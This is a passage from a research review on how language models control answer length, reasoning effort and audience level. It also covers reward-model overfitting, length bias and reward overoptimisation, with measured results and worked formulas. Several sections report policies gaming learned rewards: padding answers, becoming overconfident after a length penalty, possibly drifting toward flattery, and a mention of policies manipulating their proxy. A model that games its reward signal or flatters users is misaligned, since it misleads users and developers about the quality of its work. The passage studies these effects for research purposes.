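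*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on lengths from 16 to 8,192 words, in English and Chinese. When the instruction set an upper limit, 19 models scored above 90 out of 100. Some of these limits were easy to meet, because the same ten applied to every task and few answers would run to 8,192 words anyway. When the instruction set an exact target, 23 models scored below 60. The scoring is strict, giving 61 to an answer that is 10 per cent too short and 82 to one that is 10 per cent too long. But even the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was off by 13 per cent on average, and most of the others by 20 to 40 per cent.

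Models handled short length targets much better than long ones. The researchers attribute the errors to the models' inability to tell how many words they have written. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can partly compensate by working out the length in those steps.

By the summer of 2026, ordinary word limits seemed to cause few problems. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, with limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words. Every model's average answer was below every limit, although individual answers may have gone over. Some models wrote far less than they were allowed. With the 200-word limit, Grok 4 averaged 107 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-4o each averaged at least 185.

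Under the 1,000-word limit, the models' average answer lengths ranged from 280 to 881 words, and every model wrote more than it did with no limit. So the models responded to a high limit as if it were a request for a long answer. The longer answers also covered more of the arguments on a reference list. Answers of up to 100 words made between a quarter and a third of them, and those of 300 to 500 words made 42 to 50 per cent.

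Models still struggle to hit an exact word count, even in very short answers. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. With the plainest instruction, eleven models hit the target 49.5 per cent of the time, with an average error of 0.7 words. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 82 per cent of cases and GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, in 63 per cent. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, six of the models succeeded in 89 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all of them. This looser control is enough for someone who just wants a short answer.

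Success depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. "Use no word count except N" reduced the success rate of the eleven models to 19 per cent, and that of Claude Opus 4.8 from 81 to 24 per cent. A positive sentence could also lower success. In a separate comparison of nine models, moving the number to the end of one reduced the rate from 55 to 37 per cent. One rewording lowered the models' success by 12 points even though all five annotators read it as the same requirement as the plain version.

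These are real failures to follow a stated requirement. But a model that follows one phrasing of an instruction and not another has the ability and applies it unreliably. Varied training examples might correct this. Yuan and colleagues used a single template for all their length instructions, so their trained models could well have the same weakness.

### Long reasoning on easy questions

The length of a reasoning model's intermediate steps is separate from the length of its answer. A user may wait for thousands of tokens of reasoning and then receive one short sentence, so the problem is wasted time and money more than an unsuitable answer. The model may also have all the context it needs, because the question usually gives some indication of how much work it requires, and a policy can learn to use that indication.

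Current training does not teach models to adjust length and technical level very well. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on simple questions from 72 domains and on hard reasoning problems. No model did well on both. Models that reason before answering often spent hundreds of tokens on the simplest questions without becoming more accurate, while models that answer immediately reasoned too little on the hard problems.

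One way to measure the excess is to find the first step at which a model's provisional answer matches its final one. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that, across five models, 41 to 52 per cent of reasoning tokens came after that step. This overstates the waste, because nobody can know at that step that the answer won't change, and some of the later tokens check it.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, tested this more directly. They cut off a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning partway through a set of maths problems and made it answer at once. Of the problems it had solved with its full reasoning, it still solved over 90 per cent after three-quarters of the reasoning, about 75 per cent after half, and nearly 50 per cent after a quarter. About one in four of these problems therefore needed the second half of the reasoning.

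How much reasoning is useful depends on the problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that the best token budget is about 1,000 for the easiest level of a standard maths test and 7,500 for the hardest. Too much reasoning can also lower accuracy. One model answered 54 per cent of problems correctly when it reasoned for 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47 per cent when it used 12,000 to 16,000. Models tend to reason longer on harder problems, which could explain the difference, but accuracy fell almost as much when the researchers forced the model to keep reasoning.

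Models can also stop too early. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Balancing the Reasoning Load*, found that reasoning grew longer as problems got harder, but became shorter again on problems that a model never solved. They then trained models with a reward that favoured longer reasoning on hard problems and shorter reasoning on easy ones, estimating difficulty from how often the model's own attempts succeeded. Here too, a single policy learned to vary its length with the task. Compared with a standard reinforcement learning method, this training shortened answers by 12 per cent on average and raised accuracy by 1.85 per cent.

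Overthinking was still a problem in late 2026. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports substantial amounts of it in all six models it covers, on tests of mathematics, science and programming. The amount varied between attempts by the same model at the same question, so misjudged difficulty can't be the only cause.

### Explaining things to different readers

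Models change their explanations when the prompt names the reader. *ELI-Why* (2025) compares explanations that GPT-4 and a small Llama model wrote for readers with an elementary school, high school or graduate education, and for no stated reader. The graduate versions differed most from those for no stated reader and seemed to introduce the most new information. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar change in explanations of why a system had recommended an item. The versions for lay users avoided technical terms and pointed to features the item shared with things the user already liked.

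*ELI-Why* warns that a change in the text does not prove that it serves the intended reader better. In *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) also assessed quality. They had ten models write 43,880 explanations of 2,194 concepts and used other language models as judges, which agreed well with human judges. Quality varied considerably across audiences and models. As with length, further training of a single model brought a clear improvement, since an open model fine-tuned on examples and preferences wrote better explanations than larger models did.

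The hardest test of an explanation is whether people learn from it. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether explanations could teach people a strategy for a learning task. Model judges rated a language model's explanations highly, but learners who received them did no better than those working alone. Concise expert explanations that concentrated on the main rule did help learners who started out stronger, though this finding comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs confirmation. If it holds, a judge that rewards well-structured, thorough explanations can favour the one that teaches less, and a policy trained on such ratings would learn to write explanations that serve lay readers poorly.

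These findings apply only when the prompt describes the reader. When it didn't, GPT-4's explanations in *ELI-Why* were closest to those for elementary and high school readers. That default would suit the patient who asks about clarithromycin but would be too basic for the pharmacologist. It may still be the best guess, and the comparison does not show whether GPT-4 would notice a clue to the reader's expertise, such as "CYP3A4" in the question.

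A model can also infer too much from what it knows about a reader. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests, includes a check for this that follows earlier work by Weissburg and colleagues. The check covers 928 topics, each with five explanations of increasing complexity. The prompt describes a learner only as male or female and as Western, Arab or Asian, and the model chooses one of the five explanations. Neither detail shows how much the learner knows about the topic, so the choice should be the same for all six descriptions. A model that picks an easier explanation for some of them has adapted to a stereotype. When a reader's level isn't stated, a model therefore needs to use only the clues that bear on expertise.

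### Settings for length and effort

Developers also let people control answer length and reasoning directly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave programmers one setting for reasoning effort and another for verbosity, the length of the visible answer. Other models have a switch that turns reasoning on or off, and *LIFEBench* tests several of them in both modes. Reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on exact length targets from 55 to 61 but left Qwen3-32B's at 58.

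A verbosity setting lets one model cover a range of behaviour, as does a weight that the policy takes as an input, but someone has to choose the value. Aggarwal and colleagues likewise criticise developers for releasing separate models with and without reasoning, because users must then decide which one each question needs. A programmer who fixes the verbosity for a whole application makes the choice for all its users, including the minority who want something else.

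A developer can instead ask the model to choose the length. The system prompt of Claude 3 told it to answer very simple questions concisely and more complex or open-ended ones thoroughly. Yuan and colleagues, who wrote about this instruction in 2024, knew of no systematic evaluation of such prompts. The instruction could help only with differences that show in the question. A verbosity setting does not reveal how much the reader knows. The patient and the pharmacologist might both choose a short answer and still need different ones.

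## How a reward model overfits its data and comes to favour long answers

Training can teach a policy the wrong answer even when the prompt contains all the information the policy needs, because the reward model that scores its attempts has learned from limited data. If an answer appears in only a few comparisons, the reward model may fit a chance result as though it were a preference. With any amount of data, the reward model can also learn that long answers tend to win without capturing the reasons they win.

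### One comparison that goes the wrong way

Zhu and colleagues reduce reward overfitting to a single prompt with three possible answers. They treat it as a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses among options, called arms, whose rewards it doesn't know. Arm 1 has a true reward of 1 and arms 2 and 3 have 0, so under the Bradley–Terry formula arm 1 beats either of the others 73 per cent of the time. The data contain a thousand comparisons of arms 1 and 2, but only one of arms 1 and 3.

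The thousand comparisons settle the gap between arms 1 and 2. Arm 1 wins about 731 of them, which gives a fitted gap of $\ln(731/269) \approx 1$, with a standard error of about 0.07. But arm 3 has a 27 per cent chance of winning its only comparison. If it does, that comparison adds

$$-\log \sigma(r_3 - r_1)$$

to the loss. This term keeps shrinking as $r_3$ rises above $r_1$, and it reaches zero only at infinity. No other comparison involves arm 3, so nothing in the data holds its reward down, and the best fit puts it infinitely far ahead of arm 1. A policy trained on these rewards chooses arm 3 every time, however large the KL penalty, and earns a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

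If arm 1 wins the single comparison, the best fit puts arm 3's reward infinitely far below arm 1's. The policy then chooses correctly, but the reward model has still overfitted. It predicts that arm 3 will never beat arm 1, although arm 3 would win 27 per cent of new comparisons. The first such win in held-out data gives the model an infinite loss.

Zhu and colleagues also analyse the case where comparisons are drawn at random and the rare pair comes up once on average. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, the chance of ending up with the wrong arm is at least 9 per cent. This chance is lower than the 27 per cent for exactly one comparison because the rare pair may come up several times or not at all. The risk grows with the number of rarely compared answers. If ten answers with a true reward of 0 are each compared with arm 1 once, the chance that at least one of them wins is 96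 per cent.

The gap never becomes infinite in a real training run, because it grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of passes through the data. This is one reason stopping after one pass helps. Zhu and colleagues give another, which is that if all rewards start equal, a single training step makes each arm's reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. If arm 3 won its only comparison, arm 1 scores about +461, arm 3 scores +1 and arm 2 scores −462, so arm 1 still leads. But this score depends on how often an answer is compared as well as how good it is. An answer that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons scores +200, while one that wins 90 of 100 scores only +80.

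### Iterative data smoothing

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose iterative data smoothing, which lets training continue past the first pass but changes the labels as it goes. Each comparison starts with a label of 1, meaning complete certainty that the labeller's choice is the better answer. Every round then has two steps.

1. The reward model trains on the current labels for one pass.
2. The algorithm moves each label part of the way towards the reward model's own prediction:

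$$\text{new label} = (1-\gamma)\,\text{old label} + \gamma\,\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

$\gamma$ sets how fast the labels change, and Zhu and colleagues used 0.7 for language models. If the reward model gives two answers the same reward, it predicts 0.5, and at that value of $\gamma$ the label falls from 1 to 0.65 after one round and to about 0.55 after two. Training on a label of 0.5 moves the two rewards closer together instead of further apart.

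The method depends on the reward model learning often-compared pairs faster than rarely compared ones. A thousand comparisons of the same pair all adjust the same gap in reward, so the model learns that gap before the labels have softened much. A single comparison hardly moves the gap, so the prediction stays near 0.5 and the label drifts towards it. The comparison therefore loses its influence before the model can overfit to it.

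Zhu and colleagues state that if the procedure ran for ever, all rewards would become equal, which would make the method depend on stopping in time. But their proof uses one softened label for the comparisons that an answer wins and those that it loses, whereas the algorithm softens each label separately. With separate labels and small steps, the average label falls in fixed proportion as the gap grows, and learning stops when the prediction meets the average label. The final gap $d$ between two answers then satisfies

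$$\sigma(d) = p - d/\rho,$$

where $p$ is the share of comparisons that the first answer won, and $\rho$ is how many times faster the gap learns than the labels soften. For a common pair with $p = 0.73$ and $\rho = 10$, the reward model ends up predicting a win rate of 66 per cent. For an answer that won its only comparison, with $\rho = 0.01$, it predicts 50.1 per cent. So the method shrinks every gap, and almost eliminates those that rest on very few comparisons.

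In a bandit test with 60 comparisons, 10 or 20 arms and a single random seed, ordinary training overfitted and led the policy to a poor arm, while smoothing avoided both problems. Zhu and colleagues then trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on real prompts and answers. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to generate the labels and as the gold standard. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, while the smoothed reward models kept improving until they converged. A small policy trained on an ordinary reward model began to lose gold reward within a few thousand steps, but one trained on a smoothed reward model kept gaining. On a second dataset, of summaries, the two kinds of reward model had similar test accuracy, but the policies trained on them differed clearly in gold reward.

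The simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so they went against the gold reward only by chance. Human labellers may disagree because they want different things. Suppose the reward model gives a labeller's chosen answer only a 10 per cent chance of being the better one. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the label drops from 1 to 0.37 in one round, and the comparison then counts against the chosen answer. This is a sensible correction if the labeller clicked the wrong button, but it erases a real preference if the labeller was a pharmacologist outvoted by members of the public.

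### Rare answers and rare tasks

A rarely compared answer is in some ways like a rare task. If the preference data contain only one comparison about drug interactions, the reward model can fit it as confidently as the one between arms 1 and 3, and with as little justification. But the harm in the bandit comes from a barely tested answer displacing a well-tested one to the same prompt, whereas a rare task has no well-tested answers to displace.

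Tasks in a real network also affect each other. The bandit gives each answer a separate reward, whereas a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns from common tasks carries over to rare ones. This helps if the network has learned to favour accurate statements, but hurts if it has learned to favour numbered lists. The bandit can't show which effect is larger.

Smoothing also helps less with rare tasks than with rare answers. It leaves rarely compared answers with almost equal rewards, which is safe when another answer to the same prompt has a high reward. If all the answers have equal rewards, the optimal policy is the reference policy, so the model responds as if it had not been aligned for that task. This is better than training on chance outcomes, but it doesn't teach the model what the task requires.

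Using several models would not solve this problem, because a specialist in the rare task would have to learn from the same few comparisons.

### Length as a learned shortcut

More data would fix the overfitting in the bandit, but not length bias. Labellers often prefer a longer answer because it contains more of what they need, so a reward model that judges content poorly can still predict many of their choices from length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes such biases to compression. Training reduces many standards to one score, and that score retains surface features that are easy to detect, such as verbosity.

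Favouring long answers also works on held-out comparisons, because length and quality are correlated there too. Length bias is therefore not overfitting in the textbook sense, and a low test error does not rule it out. Iterative data smoothing does not remove it either, because comparisons between longer and shorter answers are common. The bias becomes harmful when a policy learns to add words without adding content.

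Early evidence came from work such as Singhal et al., first published in 2023. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites it and a study by Park et al. for the findings that learned rewards rise with answer length and that the policies trained on them become verbose. This happens with DPO as well as with RLHF.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, measured how much of the extra length is unnecessary. They trained two Qwen3 models, with reasoning turned off, on prompts from a public chat arena. Their standard method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They compared it with a version that reduces the reward for long answers. The table shows the results, with lengths in tokens, on two tests in which a language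 model judges the answers.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Average length | AlpacaEval score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
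| Qwen3-8B, rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Standard training doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto and raised its score by 13 points. Training with the rescaled reward raised the score by almost 16 points and hardly changed the length, so the improvement did not require longer answers. For the smaller model, standard training raised the Arena-Hard-Auto score but lowered the AlpacaEval score.

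The rescaled reward is

$$\hat R = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $R$ is the original reward on a scale from 0 to 1, $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the group's answers to that prompt. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.33. An answer twice as long as the average then needs about 25 per cent more reward to match one of average length.

Li and colleagues chose to divide the reward because subtracting a length penalty from it creates another shortcut. Suppose a model fails all eight attempts at a hard problem, so each has a reward of 0. With a subtracted penalty, the shortest failure scores highest, so training reinforces it and the model learns to give up quickly. With division, all eight scores remain 0 and no attempt gains an advantage. In the experiments, subtraction rapidly shortened the answers and lowered the task reward at every penalty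 strength they tried.

### Biases in recent reward models

Developers of reward models know about length bias, and some have corrected for it too strongly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. For each school maths question, they prepared a correct answer averaging 171 words, an incorrect answer of about the same length, and a wordier version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was short or wordy.

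The oldest of the five reward models did little better than chance with answers of normal length, but it often ranked the correct answer higher when that answer was wordy. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove any preference for long answers.

One of these newer models is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that Li and colleagues used. It gives lower scores to wordy answers to maths questions, yet answers to chat prompts doubled in length when a policy was trained on it without correction. Its scores also rise with length on RewardBench 2, a general test for reward models, with a rank correlation of 0.27. That correlation doesn't prove a bias, because longer answers to general questions may be better. But the relationship between the model's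 scores and answer length differs between tasks, so no single number can describe it for all of them.

Fein and colleagues found other biases in the same five models. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. They also preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. On questions that a reward model got right by itself, a wrong suggestion from the user led it to favour the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the model. All five were sensitive to the order of the answer options. Their scores also correlated weakly with how closely a text matched the style of particular language models.

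To correct a bias, the researchers compared a reward model's internal activations on two sets of texts, such as wordy and concise answers. The difference between the two average activations gives a direction, and they removed the activations' component along it before the model computed its score. This reduced length and hedging biases in all five models and sensitivity to order in three. The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The method failed to correct the bias towards agreeing with the user because it could not suppress agreement with wrong suggestions without also suppressing agreement with correct ones.

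MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, trained its reasoning model M1 on tasks that a program can't check, using a reward model that compares each answer with a reference answer. The reward model favoured longer outputs regardless of how good their reasoning was. Before reinforcement learning, MiniMax varied the lengths in the reward model's training data, added examples designed to expose the bias and changed the model's architecture, but policies still often learned to exploit length during training.

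MiniMax therefore monitored output length throughout policy training and recalibrated the reward model immediately if outputs grew longer without more success on the tasks. It gives no figures for the length bias before or after, so its account is a developer's experience rather than a measured result. But the approach makes sense, since a policy in training produces answers that the reward model's original data did not contain.

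### A length penalty that creates another bias

Removing one bias from the reward can make a policy exploit another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Unlike ordinary overoptimisation, it results from the correction itself and can occur even under moderate optimisation.

They demonstrated the effect with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. They trained it for 600 steps with GRPO, using general chat prompts and the same Skywork reward model as Li and colleagues. They left the reward unchanged in one setting and subtracted 4 or 8 points for every hundred tokens in the other two. They repeated each setting with four random seeds. The table compares training without a penalty and with the 8-point penalty.

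| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that the confidence is uninformative. TriviaQA is a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change. A developer who checked only answer length and the MMLU score would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

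Training without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the fall in accuracy. Confidence probably rose because hedging takes words and reward models already score hedged answers lower, so a length penalty further favours leaving hedges out. This does not fully explain why the model also answered more questions wrongly, and the experiment did not isolate the cause. A model that writes less may draw on less of its knowledge before giving an answer.

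Agreement with the user did not change significantly in this experiment, although length and agreement can be linked. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour flattery in some settings.

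The experiment used one small model, one reward model and a subtracted penalty, the form that Li and colleagues found harmful. A rescaled reward might do less damage. However, Li and colleagues reported only scores and lengths for their chat models, so their results do not show whether those models also became overconfident.

### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a correction

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for instance by counting how often it ranks the better of two answers first. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can show that the correction worked, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

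The proof uses a simple model in which each answer has three numerical features: length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. The learned reward adds up all three, and the correction removes length from the sum. The three features are unrelated in the test set, but length may be correlated with the other two in the reference policy's answers.

Suppose the features of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed with variance 1, and quality and confidence are uncorrelated. Optimising against a reward then shifts each feature's average by an amount that depends on its correlation with the features in the reward. Removing length from the reward changes average confidence by $-\rho_{LC}/\beta$ and average quality by $-\rho_{LQ}/\beta$, where $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality. The table gives four cases with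 $\beta = 1$. It follows the published construction, except that longer answers are less confident in the second and third cases, as in the hedging example.

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
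| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are identical. They differ only in the reference policy, and therefore in what the trained policy loses when length stops earning reward. A larger test set, or one with more kinds of question, would not reveal this difference if its answers still came from a source other than the policy.

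The proof defines substitution broadly, as any change in confidence when quality fails to improve. This includes a fall in confidence, which many developers would welcome. The theorem also has an exception when the test answers come from the reference policy and the tester knows $\beta$. The tester can then reweight the answers to estimate what the trained policy would do, though the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

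Despite the theorem, a fixed test is a fair guide to which reward model will train a better policy, though it can't rule out a particular side effect. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen et al. with ten reward models of varying quality. The models' accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of the same test, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning.

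Huang et al. correct for length by estimating how reward varies with length over a whole collection of answers and subtracting the trend. When Lamparth and colleagues applied this correction to five reward models, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval prompts. But policy training and best-of-$n$ sampling both compare answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now tended to score longer answers lower, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. With one reward model, the accuracy of best-of-$n$ sampling on school maths fell by 3.6 percentage points.

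Testing the policy's own answers would reveal such effects. Lamparth and colleagues recommend comparing policies trained with and without the correction, using at least two reference policies, on true quality and on other features that the correction might disturb. They name length, confidence and agreement with the user as the minimum, but the comparison would still miss effects on any feature that isn't measured. Of 30 published works on correcting biases, none reported all the evidence needed to establish success, though most of the corrections may well work. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, and twelve others reported a gain in quality measured on the policy's own answers but didn't report side effects.

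### When a task needs length

Length is a bias when extra words raise the reward without making the answer better for the task, but some tasks need content that takes more words to write. Lamparth and colleagues similarly call a feature spurious if it gives no further information about the true reward once the prompt and the answer's other features are known. The maths test of Fein and colleagues comes close to this standard, since the wordy answer solves the same problem as the concise one.

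By this standard, the same number of words can be padding in one answer and necessary in another. Suppose a patient asks about clarithromycin, and the reward model scores a 300-word answer one point higher than an 80-word answer purely because it is longer. When a pharmacologist asks, the 300-word answer scores two points higher because it includes the concentrations and the alternative statins. A penalty of one point per hundred words lowers the longer answer's score by 2.2 points more than the shorter one's. The patient now gets the short answer, as intended, but the short answer also leads by 0.2 points for the pharmacologist. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability, the pharmacologist gets the short one 88 per cent of the time.

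Li and colleagues found the same kind of damage in mathematics, where most of a response is reasoning and a program checks the result. Compared with standard training, a fixed limit of about 4,000 tokens during training lowered accuracy only from 87.2 to 86.5 per cent on MATH500, a set of mostly easier problems, but from 41.0 to 32.5 per cent on AIME 2024, a hard competition test. Training with the rescaled reward instead produced a model that scored 88.7 and 44.0 per cent and used far fewer tokens than the one from standard training.

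Its advantage is that it compares each answer with others to the same prompt. If a problem needs long reasoning, the whole group of answers is long and none gets an extra penalty for its length. But this comparison is not enough by itself. An earlier method by Arora and Zanette also compared answers this way, and in its stronger setting accuracy on the hard test stayed at 41.3 per cent while accuracy on the easier problems fell to 60.5 per cent. A uniform limit, by contrast, had hurt performance on the hard problems.

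A single reward function can include a correction that depends on the prompt, but the reward model must then identify when extra content is useful. The group's average length doesn't show this, because it measures how long the policy's current answers are. If the policy's answers to pharmacologists are already too short, the average is too short as well, and a fuller answer gets a higher rescaled reward only if the added content raises the reward model's score by more than the length penalty.

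## How optimising a reward model too far lowers real quality

A flawed reward model does little harm until someone uses its scores to select answers or train a policy. Selecting strongly for high scores favours answers that the reward model overrates, so the score can keep rising while quality falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a reliable guide once people start to aim for it. The law goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on monetary policy. Developers had often seen the effect in language models before Gao and colleagues measured it carefully in 2022.

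### The original measurements

Tracing the rise and fall of quality would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human labellers. This 6-billion-parameter model, from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and scored its answers with the gold model. They set the initial policy's average score to zero.

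They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. The gold reward $R$ followed one formula for best-of-$n$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

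The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon the gains run out. Gao and colleagues fitted both separately for each method. They found the formulas by trying different curves. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-$n$ formula, which they chose using data on up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), correctly predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats).

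### Where the curves peak

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak and its height are

$$d^{*} = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^{*} = \frac{a^{2}}{4b}.$$

The gold score peaks at a distance of $a/(2b)$, although one caption in the paper gives this value as the maximum score itself. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Solving $\log n - (n-1)/n = 6.25$ gives an $n$ of about 1,400, and the gold reward there is 1.25.

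The curve is quite flat around this point. The gold reward is 0.90 with ten draws, 1.18 with a hundred, and 1.16 with 60,000. A developer who stops at a hundred draws loses only 6 per cent of the best possible gain and makes 1,300 fewer draws per prompt.

For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, which gives

$$d^{*} = e^{\,a/b - 1}, \qquad R^{*} = b\,d^{*}.$$

Because $b$ is in the exponent, a small change in $b$ moves the peak far. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the peak is at 7.4 nats, with a gold reward of 1.36. With $b = 0.4$, it is at 20 nats, with a gold reward of 1.79. Past the peak, a policy can lose all the gold reward it gained. According to the formulas, this happens at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-$n$ and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

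These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters gave the highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer among a hundred was a muddled description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The top answer among 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge's.

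Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold reward model only roughly approximates human judgement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this second gap between the gold reward and what people want. The quality of a real policy, as people judge it, could therefore start to fall before the gold curve does.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the coefficients $a$ and $b$ both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. In reinforcement learning, $a$ stayed roughly constant while $b$ fell as the reward model grew, so the policy could move further before quality declined.

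More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave the same gold reward as training on them once, while training once on 8,000 comparisons gave a much higher gold reward.

The size of the policy made surprisingly little difference to overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

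The KL penalty, the standard safeguard, worked no better than stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but at any given divergence it raised the proxy reward without changing the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A KL divergence that is safe for one optimisation method may not suit another. Best-of-$n$ picks from answers sampled from the initial policy, while reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step and uses far more KL divergence for the same gain. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

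### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both are normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores partly means choosing lucky errors. Of each extra point of proxy reward, the share that is real is on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

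If the error varies as much as the gold reward, the gold reward still rises, but only by half a point for each extra point of proxy reward. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, a term from Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, and link it to the coefficient $a$.

The gold reward falls only if the proxy becomes less accurate as the policy changes. The policy starts to produce answers unlike any in the comparisons, and patterns that held in the data stop holding. This effect is called extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the range of lengths that labellers saw, but the policy goes on to write answers well beyond that range. Gao and colleagues attribute the coefficient $b$ mostly to this effect, which fits their finding that larger reward models have a smaller $b$.

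The classification has two more categories. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers may be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and cautioned that their formulas might not hold for more capable ones.

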